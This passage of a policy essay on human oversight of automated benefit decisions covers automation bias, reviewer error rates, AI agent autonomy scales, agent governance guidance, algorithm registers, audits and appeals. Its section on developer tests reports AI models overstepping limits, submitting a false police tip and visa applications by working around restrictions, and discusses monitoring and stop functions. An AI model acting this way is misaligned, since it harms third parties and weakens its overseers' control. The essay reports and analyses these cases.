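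Blame then tends to fall on the person who had the least control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, which include plane crashes and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the nearest human operator took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation. The benefits official who has 36 seconds for each refusal is in the same position. The official signs the letter, but the file does not name the people who chose the model and set the pace.

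This probably makes review worse as well as unfair. An official who wrongly overrides the system is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who wrongly approves its output can at least say they followed the system. An official worried about blame will therefore approve, and the Polish figures seem to fit this pattern closely. In the Dutch scandal, the blame went past officials to the parents, whom the authorities treated as fraudsters for years.

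Wilson and colleagues call this problem humanwashing, which they define, by analogy with greenwashing, as language about human involvement that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In an engineering control loop, a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensor registers the result. Decision systems usually lack this feedback, so a caseworker who approves a refusal doesn't learn whether the household won its appeal or lost its flat.

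That seems right, and it fits the professionals' complaint that nobody told them how their choices had turned out. But the paper is an argument about words and does not measure how often the phrase misleads people. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are still useful for saying who acts when, but an agency that uses them as evidence that the decisions are good is humanwashing.

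### Reviewers who caught the errors

The best evidence against Green's second step comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare model. From August 2016, call workers saw the model's 1-to-20 score when they decided whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical glitch fed some wrong data into the model, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with the workers' decisions.

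The call workers used the software but did not follow it blindly. After its introduction, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Later visits supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the rest.

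Workers did less well with scores that were too high. If the software marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers overrode 34% of all these marks and 43% of the mistaken ones, so they were only somewhat more likely to override a mark when it was wrong.

Putting these figures straight into the error formula would be wrong, because the recalculated score is only the software's best estimate of risk, and a worker who drops a correctly marked case may have heard something on the phone that justifies it. The workers also may not have noticed any errors. They may have just listened to the call, formed a view and given the score some weight. This makes little difference to a family, but it matters for the design of other systems because it suggests that a reviewer needs an independent view of the case more than skill at spotting faulty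 software.

Allegheny's workers had that independent view because they took the calls themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned the job before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, but their study can't settle this. By 2026, many caseworkers will have decided claims only with a score in front of them.

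Explanations do not account for the difference between the two cases, because the Allegheny workers and the Dutch officials both got a score with no reasons attached. The researchers even suspect that reasons could have done harm, by giving the Allegheny workers a convenient summary to trust instead of the records. The Dutch officials needed a rule that let them treat a small mistake as minor more than they needed an explanation.

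### Proof before use

Green proposes testing human oversight rather than removing it. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. It would then publish this case and get democratic approval before using the system. Usually, an agency promises oversight and someone else discovers years later that it failed.

The city's proof would be an estimate of h and f. It could have its officials review 1,000 old claims for which a senior panel has worked out the correct result, 200 that the system decided wrongly and 800 that it decided correctly. Suppose the officials correct 100 of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 24 of the correct ones. They would make about four corrections for every new mistake, which looks excellent.

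The reviewers in the test corrected 100 of 200 errors (h = 0.5) and spoiled 24 of 800 correct decisions (f = 0.03), the same rates that made things worse at the start of this section. The test looks good only because a fifth of its claims contain errors, compared with one in 25 in the real queue. The city has to apply the two rates to its actual workload, which would show that its officials should review refusals and leave most awards alone. Reviewers may also do worse in practice than in the test, since people tend to look less carefully when errors are rare.

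The city could also copy the Dane County design and show caseworkers the score for a random half of claims. If decisions are no better with the score, the city can stop paying for it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing automation bias has distorted an overseer's decision requires a stable idea of the correct outcome, which many tasks lack. The city can test whether officials replace €1,700 with €1,200, because one of those figures is wrong, but it can't test in the same way whether they recognise "exceptional hardship". For that judgement, it could give the same files to several officials and see how far they agree, and whether the system's recommendation shifts all their decisions in the same direction. Agreement is a weaker standard than accuracy, but if officials split evenly on the same file, the city would at least know that their review offers households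 little protection.

Green's requirement would slow governments down, and a town hall with one caseworker can't run a trial of this size, but towns that buy the same software could run one together. The 1,000 test claims take about 330 hours, a hundredth of the time full review takes every year. With the officials in this example, full review would also leave more households with the wrong decision.

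## Supervising AI agents that act in many steps

The city can test its reviewers on old claims because each claim ends in one output that an official either accepts or changes. An AI agent, by contrast, may have searched registers, written to people and altered records before it produces anything that looks like a decision. An official who disagrees at that point can still correct the award, but can't take back a letter that has reached the applicant's employer.

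### Forty actions per claim

Suppose the city replaces its scoring software with an agent that handles each claim in about 40 actions, from opening the form to sending the letter. That makes 4 million actions a year, or 16,000 every working day. Most are trivial, such as opening a file. The few that matter may come anywhere in the sequence, and some take effect at once.

Small error rates also add up. If the agent gets each action right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. Roughly 3,900 households a year would have at least one mistake in their claim. If the agent were right 99% of the time, about a third of all claims would contain a mistake. These figures are probably too high, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases and a good agent corrects some of its own. But they show why an agent can look very reliable at each step and much less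 reliable over a whole task.

Legal tests for automation mostly concern a single decision with a single legal effect. A court applying Article 22 of the GDPR can ask whether software alone refused a claim. The court would have more trouble classifying an AI agent's choice to demand a payslip from a household, or to allow ten days for a reply instead of thirty, even though a household that misses the deadline may lose the benefit. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an earlier step can count as the decision if a later one draws strongly on it, but it is uncertain whether a court would extend that reasoning from a credit score to an agent's deadline.

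### The stage that was still hypothetical in 2023

Autonomous AI was the last of CLAD's four stages of AI development. CLAD classed the first two stages as weak AI and the last two as strong AI. It expected governments to get used to sensors, smart devices and implants before they had to deal with machines that make their own decisions.

AI agents can act autonomously without having every trait CLAD assigns to its fourth stage. Most run on language models, which belong to CLAD's second stage because they generate text, and they act through web forms and databases rather than robots. An agent in 2026 can plan a task, choose its tools and try something else when the first attempt fails. CLAD also lists feeling as a fourth-stage trait, but whether an agent feels anything makes no difference to the household whose claim it closes. A government that waited for the whole fourth stage before writing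 rules for autonomous systems would act far too late.

In the Charter's chapter on policy and public services, CLAD expects automation to lead to "machine-machine coordination" and so to lower costs. A benefits agent that queries the tax office's agent fits that description. CLAD's demand for human monitoring covers both agents, but CLAD doesn't say what an official should watch when the two agents work out a household's income between them.

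### Levels of agent autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with five levels. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The table applies these levels to the benefits office.

| Level | What the model controls | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that happens next | Summarises an applicant's letter |
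| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends a claim to the ordinary or the hardship queue |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what input | Chooses to look up a household in the tax register |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Gathers documents, drafts a decision and sends it |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs itself | Builds its own link between benefit files and another database |

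People still determine which functions exist at the fourth level, but not at the fifth. The argument against building such systems is roughly as follows.

1. Each level transfers some control from people to the model.
2. Models make mistakes, and mistakes spread further when the model controls more. A wrong fact in a summary can lead to the wrong tool and then to a series of wrong actions.
3. Up to the fourth level, developers can contain the damage by limiting the functions available. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get past those limits.
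4. Full autonomy brings no clear benefit that would justify this.
5. Developers should therefore stop short of it.

Mitchell and colleagues support the second and fourth steps with a review of product marketing, surveys, case studies and news articles, which they sorted under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. The review is a useful catalogue of what could go wrong, but they did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level of autonomy. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, grow with autonomy, so it is a little surprising that they count none of these as a clear benefit at the highest level.

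Some people want full autonomy because they hope it will teach us about human intelligence or offset human irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control even over a general intelligence. This mostly restates their position, but supporters of full autonomy also need to explain why relieving hunger requires a system that nobody can stop.

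A bigger problem is that the text and the scale define a fully autonomous agent differently. In the text, such an agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", while the scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. Programmers now use code-writing agents every day, usually in a closed environment. The scale's wording implies that nobody should have built these agents, although most of them are acceptable under the text's definition. What an agent can access also matters more to the city than its level, because an agent that writes a few lines of code to add up rents, with no connection to anything else, is much safer than a fourth-level agent that can make payments.

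*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defends a similar position but uses "fully autonomous" only for systems that develop their own objectives. The benefits agent would not qualify no matter what code it wrote, because the city gave it its goal.

Another scale, published by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang in 2025, defines levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability. This approach is more helpful to a public office because the office can buy a very capable agent and still require it to stop and ask the user.

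### What official guidance recommends

Singapore published what it describes as the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. Its digital ministry announced the guide on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the guide, updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary. However, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

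Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the four parts of the guidance: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping end users act responsibly. For the housing-benefit city, these amount to five main measures.

- Narrow permissions. The agent can read the tax record of the household whose claim is open, but can't search for other people or change the register.
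- Approval before serious or irreversible acts. An official has to agree before the agent deletes data, pays out money or refuses a claim.
- Activity records. The city keeps a log of what the agent read, what it did and who approved it.
- A stop function. Halting the agent must also withdraw its access, cancel anything it has scheduled and leave officials a list of half-finished claims. Otherwise a letter timed for Friday may still go out after someone stopped the agent on Thursday.
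- A named person. One manager answers for the agent and has the authority to restrict or stop it.

Permissions are probably the most valuable of the five because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without write access to the tax register can't corrupt it, whereas approval depends on a person who may be tired or busy. According to Computer Weekly, the Singaporean guidance treats automation bias and unauthorised actions as specific risks of agents, so it evidently does not treat approval as sufficient.

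However, if the agent can't contact anyone or correct anything, officials have to do that work, and the city loses much of its reason for buying an agent. The city therefore has to decide separately whether to permit each action.

### One claim from start to finish

The household in the running example earns €1,200 a month, but the tax register still shows €1,700. The agent might process its claim as follows.

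| Step | Agent's action | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the application | None; access covers this household only |
| 2 | Reads the tax and rent registers | None; the agent can't change them |
| 3 | Notices the two income figures and asks the applicant for a payslip | None for a standard letter; officials read a sample |
| 4 | Proposes to contact the former employer | Approval, because the enquiry reveals that the person has claimed benefit |
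| 5 | Proposes to close the claim if no payslip arrives | Approval, because closing it refuses the benefit |
| 6 | Proposes to use €1,200 instead of €1,700 | Approval by someone who can see both sources |
| 7 | Drafts the decision | None yet |
| 8 | Sends the decision and starts the payment | Approval for refusals and disputed figures; monitoring for other awards, if the law allows them to be automatic |

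Closing an incomplete file in step 5 leaves the household without money. This step is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like routine administration, and a supplier may well describe it that way. The household may not have replied because the letter went to an old address. Robodebt also treated silence as a reason to proceed against people, with very bad results.

If the city requires approval for every action, officials end up clicking through requests routinely. At ten seconds per action, 4 million approvals take about 11,100 hours, which is work for seven officials, each clicking 360 times an hour. They could not understand what they were approving. Worse, after a few hundred harmless requests to open a file, an official is likely to approve a request to close a claim just as routinely.

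Step 8 can go wrong even with far fewer requests. The agent produces both the well-written draft and the summary of the evidence that the official sees. If the agent overlooked the payslip, the summary will probably leave it out too, and the draft will agree with the summary. So the official needs the original documents on the screen and a list of anything the agent looked for but did not find.

Requiring approval only for carefully chosen steps takes less staff time than requiring it for every step. Reviewing the 20,000 refusals, which now include closures, and the 6,000 awards with conflicting figures takes about 8,700 hours at 20 minutes each. If the agent also asks 3,000 times to contact an employer or landlord, at five minutes a request, that adds 250 hours. Six officials could do all of this by reading the files for about 20 requests each a day, whereas approving every step would occupy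 seven officials who only click a button. The city would still need to sample the remaining awards.

### Agents in government service

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system previously used as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that tenders would be entirely free of corruption. Diella was to take over decisions on tenders step by step. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained formally accountable. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be.

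Diella's ministerial title reveals little about how autonomous it is. If it ranks the bids and an official awards the contract, it is a decision-support tool. If the ranking determines the winner, whoever writes the criteria has great power over the result. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned people, not the software, but they are a good reason to want outsiders to inspect how the agency configures Diella, because someone could set it up to favour a company.

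The United Arab Emirates has gone further with everyday services. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, plans a government built around AI by 2027. In October 2025 it presented TAMM AutoGov, which renews licences, pays bills and books medical appointments for residents who have set their preferences. The federal government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Yet in its AI charter, the UAE Government emphasises the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" and wants human oversight to correct errors and biases. The plans and the charter are compatible if people supervise the agents without approving each action. But like CLAD, the Emirates do not specify which decisions a person has to make.

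Ukraine started with a single, fairly safe task. Since September 2025, logged-in users of its Diia.AI assistant have been able to get an official income certificate by asking for one in a chat. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot a GOV.UK assistant that guides jobseekers through public services. Users are meant to be able to control what it remembers and to opt out.

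In Abu Dhabi, Ukraine and the UK, these agents mainly act for a resident who has asked for something and can check whether it arrived. Diella's work affects companies that did not choose to deal with it and may never learn why they lost. CLAD's principle of user control is much easier to follow when an agent acts for a resident, because the resident can approve its actions. The housing-benefit agent helps the household collect documents and then judges the claim, so the city could sensibly split these jobs between two agents with separate permissions. The agent helping the household might even flag an error in the register, which a system with a target for closed claims would be less likely to do.

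To judge the supervision of these agents, the public would need to know how often each one makes a mistake, how often a person steps in, and how long mistakes go unnoticed. Launch announcements are a poor guide to how well the agents or their supervision work.

### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

Some of the best evidence on how long mistakes last comes from a developer's own tests. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed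 that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report another case in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public form in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application.

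Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, where the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task.

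The police tip also shows how hard it is to supervise an agent by listing what it must not do. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody had thought of a police tip line, but the omission would not have mattered if the test had technically limited the agent to reading pages. A city that writes "do not refuse claims without approval" into its agent's instructions could easily forget to forbid closing them too. The agent also needed only a browser and a form to send the tip, so a ban that starts at Mitchell's fifth level might not have prevented it.

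These were tests by a developer, and an agent working on random websites will meet more surprises than one that handles only housing claims. The city would also hear from households that wrongly lost their benefit, whereas no applicant was waiting for an answer from the Philadelphia police. But Anthropic built the model, kept its records and employs people to look for this kind of behaviour. A town hall that buys an agent has none of these advantages, and households that receive slightly too little may never complain.

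Officials can also keep records without being able to read them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would take officials about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 96 people. At that volume, supervisors have to let software do most of the reading, while they decide what it should look for, test whether it finds known errors, and examine the cases it selects.

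Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This works as a stop function, though the company used it only after the damage, however small, had been done. White House officials now say that AI companies must report incidents immediately and that this is "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that the officials did not make the penalties clear.

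Benefits offices should also expect AI agents to submit claims. The site's spam handling, not Anthropic's monitoring, kept the false tip from reaching detectives. An office that receives thousands of online claims will need its own way to check whether a real household sent each one, without shutting out people who use an agent because they can't manage the form alone.

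## Registers, audits and the citizen's right to challenge a decision

The officials who review claims or approve an AI agent's actions all work for the city that bought the software. If the city chooses an unlawful rule, as the Australian government did in Robodebt, its reviewers will probably apply that rule faithfully. Someone outside the benefits office then has to find the mistake, whether an auditor, a journalist reading a public register or a household whose claim the city refused.

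Section 5.4 of CLAD's Ibero-American Charter proposes a national public register of public-sector algorithms and a national authority to supervise, audit and evaluate them. The authority might also award quality seals. The Charter doesn't call for the authority to be independent of the government whose systems it audits, which is a serious omission. Its accountability principle is more tentative, since the Spanish text has member states create supervisory bodies *en su caso* (where appropriate). CLAD's English version translates this as "in each case", which makes an option look like a duty.

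### What a register entry contains

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. The Dutch and British registers collect broadly similar information. An entry for the city's housing-benefit risk model might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk of fraud or error in housing benefit claims |
| Effect | The software refuses claims that score above 0.8 |
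| Legal basis | The benefit law and the article that permits automation |
| Data | Application form, tax register, rent register, past claims |
| Responsible | Supplier's name; head of the benefits office |
| Human role | An official reviews each refusal for 20 minutes |
| Tests | Error rate, date and result of the last check for bias |
| Appeals | Where to object, and by when |

A tenants' group could learn from this entry that the model uses the tax register, and could then ask how old the register's figures are. If the city had written only that the model "supports the efficient processing of claims", the entry would be true but would give the group almost nothing to ask about.

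The EU is building its own register for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires the provider to enter the system in an EU database before selling it, and a public authority to register its use before switching it on. Private deployers don't have to register unless they act for a public body. The Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the provider to describe the system's purpose, input data and basic operating logic. The public authority adds its name, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its impact assessments.

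The public can learn least about the systems that can contribute to a person's arrest or deportation. Anyone can read most of the database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a closed section. Authorities don't have to file summaries of their impact assessments even there.

The database also includes listed systems that a provider has declared not to be high-risk. The European Commission wanted to end the duty to register these systems, which it considered a proportionate way to reduce paperwork, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. Lawmakers kept the duty, but in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they shortened the form by deleting the field in which providers summarised their reasons. A journalist can still see which exemption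 a provider claims, but only the authorities can ask for the assessment behind it.

The EU database would leave out the city's benefit calculator and schemes like Robodebt because they fall outside the AI Act. The Dutch register is better here because it also includes simple rule-based algorithms that affect people.

### How complete the registers are

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations. The organisations reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the national register, which had opened almost two years earlier. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The register has grown since, but its length doesn't show how many systems are missing. The Court of Audit could calculate the percentage only because it asked the organisations directly.

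The British government made register entries compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025. In 2024, the National Audit Office had found that 37% of the 87 bodies answering its survey already used AI, many of them for more than one purpose. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had catalogued 55 automated tools, so the register was incomplete.

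In Colombia, researchers produced the fullest early inventory of automated decision systems in the public sector. Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena published a map of 113 systems in 2023, though nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can also lose their funding, and an agency has no duty to tell them when it changes a model.

Agencies sometimes leave systems out of registers because they don't know what to report. *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial en la administración pública* (Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel, 2024) describes a pilot of Chile's rules on algorithmic transparency in which participants were unsure how AI, an algorithm and an automated decision system differ. A form that asked "Does software help decide what people get or owe?" would probably capture more of the relevant systems.

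### Assessing the effects on people in advance

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The city would have to describe how it will use the model, for how long and how often, which groups the model is likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also have to explain how people will oversee the model and what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then have to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

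For the risk model, an honest assessment would mention people whose earnings change from month to month, because their applications often won't match the tax register. The city might then have an official check such claims before refusing them. A careless assessment could state that the model "may affect applicants" and that staff have had training. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the city starts using the model, so the duty's effect depends heavily on whether anyone outside the city reads it, and the public database carries only a summary.

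The impact assessment is among the duties that lawmakers postponed to December 2027. They did not postpone the duty to register or the right to an explanation. On paper, both have applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. But lawmakers did postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so an authority can plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to register or explain until December 2027. It may be able to wait even longer with older systems.

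### What an audit tests

An auditor first checks whether the system matches its register entry. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, looking at who was responsible for them, the model and its data, privacy, security and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The problems in the other six included weak control over how the algorithm performed, possible bias and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. A household could not have detected most of these faults from the letter informing it of a decision.

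The auditor also has to test the results. CLAD's reliability principle calls for a system to give the same results under the same conditions, which newer models don't always do. Yorke had a language model sort parliamentary questions by topic, and ran one set-up five times without changing anything. The model gave 5.4% of the questions a different topic at least once. If it sorted the city's 100,000 claims with the same inconsistency, the treatment of about 5,400 households would depend on the run. Yorke also compared eight set-ups of nearly equal accuracy, and 24.3% of questions got different topics across them.

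A supplier can make such a system look more accurate by choosing which cases to count. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. An auditor should therefore ask which cases the supplier left out of its figures.

An average error rate can also hide which households are wrongly refused most often. Suppose that 15,000 of the city's 20,000 refusals go to households with irregular earnings and 5,000 to households with steady ones. The auditor reviews 500 refusals from each group and finds 90 wrong in the first (18%) and 30 in the second (6%). A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. If those rates hold for all refusals, the city wrongly refused about 2,700 households with irregular earnings and 300 with steady ones. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 1,000 files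 takes about 330 hours.

The file includes earnings but usually not ethnicity or religion, so the city may be unable to test for the discrimination that people fear most. Since July 2026 the AI Act has allowed deployers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Union did not require anyone to run these tests. It also barred other parties from accessing the data, which on a literal reading could exclude the independent auditor whose findings people would be most likely to believe.

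Bodies that enforce equality law can also ask the market surveillance authority for the documents on a high-risk system, and the authority must get them from the city or the supplier if necessary. This is useful if somebody has already raised a suspicion, but it doesn't help an equality body choose which of several hundred systems to look at.

The Charter's English translation makes the auditor's independence even less certain. In the Spanish text, CLAD calls for periodic evaluations of the AI systems through which algorithms operate. The English version has "assessment of AI systems by algorithm operators", so a reader would conclude that the city should audit itself.

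### A refused claim, from notice to court

Suppose the city runs the risk model on the household with the outdated tax record. The model counts the €500 gap between the household's declared income and the register's figure as a sign of a false claim. The score is 0.83, so the city refuses the claim and the household loses €340 a month.

The household must learn of the refusal, and of the software's part in it, before it can challenge the decision. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and judged 93% of them wrong. The agency had posted many notices to online accounts that people no longer opened, so their time to appeal ran out before they knew of the accusation. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the city to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make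 or help make decisions about them. A letter by post would be safer than an online notice.

To learn the reasons for the decision, the household can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements, under the European Commission's *Article 86*. This entitles the household to an explanation, but not to a new decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's own view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 would not apply if the plain benefit calculator had refused the claim.

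AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an opinion article arguing that the right in Article 86 may achieve little because it is overshadowed by the older GDPR right. That seems too pessimistic for public benefits. The GDPR's specific right to information about the logic of a decision is tied to the fully automated decisions in Article 22. Article 86 also covers refusals that an official signs on the basis of a score, a common practice in many offices.

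The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the firm had reached its assessment, it cited trade secrets. Three points in the ruling would help the household.

- The person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. It must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough.
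- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- A company can't refuse merely by invoking a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right.

The city could write that the model scored the claim at 0.83 because of a €500 gap between two income figures, and that the score would have been 0.41 if they had matched. The household would then know which document to find. But such an explanation can be true and still mislead. Suppose the applicant's neighbourhood added 0.1 to the score. Without that, the score would have been 0.73 and the claim would also have gone through. The city could correctly cite either factor, and it has a good reason to cite the income. Since the court requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, a fair one should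 include every factor that could have changed the outcome.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly says that people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court.

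The household then objects and sends proof that the part-time job has ended. In Spain, it would usually have one month to ask the city to reconsider and two months to go to court. Someone with the power to change the result should now review the file, but the AI Act contains no general right to such a review. The household must rely on data protection law if the decision was fully automated, and otherwise on national rules about appeals.

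If the city still refuses, a court can examine the decision. By then the household may have gone five months without €1,700 in benefit, and the landlord may not have waited for the rent. The judge also needs evidence of what the software did, but the city may have deleted its logs if it kept them only for the six-month minimum.

Two articles of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention cover this whole sequence in general terms. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Authorities must document systems that could significantly affect those rights and, where appropriate, give people enough information to contest decisions the systems made or substantially informed. People must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. In some cases they should be able to contest the use of the system itself, which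 the EU's right to an explanation doesn't cover. That would let the household argue that the city shouldn't score applicants at all.

Article 15 also requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The explanatory report's example is human review before or after a decision. States should also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These articles are well designed, but the treaty isn't in force, and much of Article 14 depends on remedies that states must already provide under other law.

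### The appeals that the translation lost

The Spanish version of the CLAD charter gives a household more scope to challenge a decision than the English version does. The Spanish transparency principle lets people appeal a system's potential effects (*se permitirá apelar sus potenciales efectos*). The English version instead says to "make use of AI potential effects", which has no clear meaning.

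Section 4.3 of the Spanish text calls for simple explanations of algorithm-based decisions and their consequences, good or bad, and says the decisions must always be open to appeal (*siempre recurribles*). CLAD's English version keeps the simple explanations but omits the consequences and the appeals. CLAD's own examples of these decisions include eligibility for government aid, so the omitted words apply directly to the household's situation.

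The fairness principle in the English version still mentions a "possibility of challenging the decisions made by algorithm systems" and compensation for damage from bad predictions or decisions. But a possibility of challenge is weaker than a rule that every such decision is open to appeal, and a legislator working from the English could create a few exceptions without noticing any conflict with the Charter.

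No household has lost a legal right through the gap in the English text, because the Charter is voluntary in every language. But a voluntary text has its effect through the people who read and copy it, and much of the international discussion is in English. The Spanish text also has a gap. CLAD doesn't say who should decide the appeal, so a second computer program might satisfy *siempre recurribles* ("always open to appeal").

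Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel complain that the wider debate has concentrated on technical matters and neglected people's right to an explanation. They give the example of someone who can't find out why a hospital bed or a school place went to another person. They call for binding legislation, since soft law of this kind doesn't oblige anybody.

### Who appeals

Even a generous right of appeal helps only people who use it. In Britain, claimants have won well over half of the tribunal hearings about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in recent years. Yet fewer than one in ten initial decisions reach a tribunal. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, but the success rate still suggests that many people accept a wrong decision.

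People have understandable reasons for giving up. An appeal takes time, documents and some confidence in dealing with officials. Illness, debt, poor command of the language and fear of losing other benefits make it harder, and these are more common among people who need the money most. A household that loses €12 a month because of a faulty update may also reasonably decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

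This also distorts what the city learns. Suppose that, among the 3,000 wrongly refused households from the audit, half of those with steady earnings appeal but only one in twenty of the others do.

| Earnings | Wrongly refused | Appeal | Left uncorrected if all appeals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Irregular | 2,700 | 135 | 2,565 |
| Total | 3,000 | 285 | 2,715 |

Households with irregular earnings suffered nine times as many errors as the other group, but a manager who looked only at appeals would think both groups were affected about equally. The manager might also take 285 appeals out of 20,000 refusals as a sign that people are satisfied.

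A citizen who wins a challenge doesn't necessarily help anyone else. Australia's tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department kept using it. A government can also avoid a wider ruling by cancelling the disputed decision, as the department did when Madeleine Masterton took her Robodebt case to the Federal Court in 2019. It cancelled her debt, which removed the reason for a judgment. In the Dutch childcare scandal, parents did appeal, but until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority's harsh reading of the law.

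### From one complaint to all of them

Audits and collective complaints can uncover problems that individual appeals miss. The auditor found the 2,700 households by sampling cases rather than waiting for people to come forward. In Australia, lawyers followed Masterton's case with one for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The class action that followed covered hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never appealed. In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil society groups challenged the SyRI system, and the court struck down the legislation for everyone.

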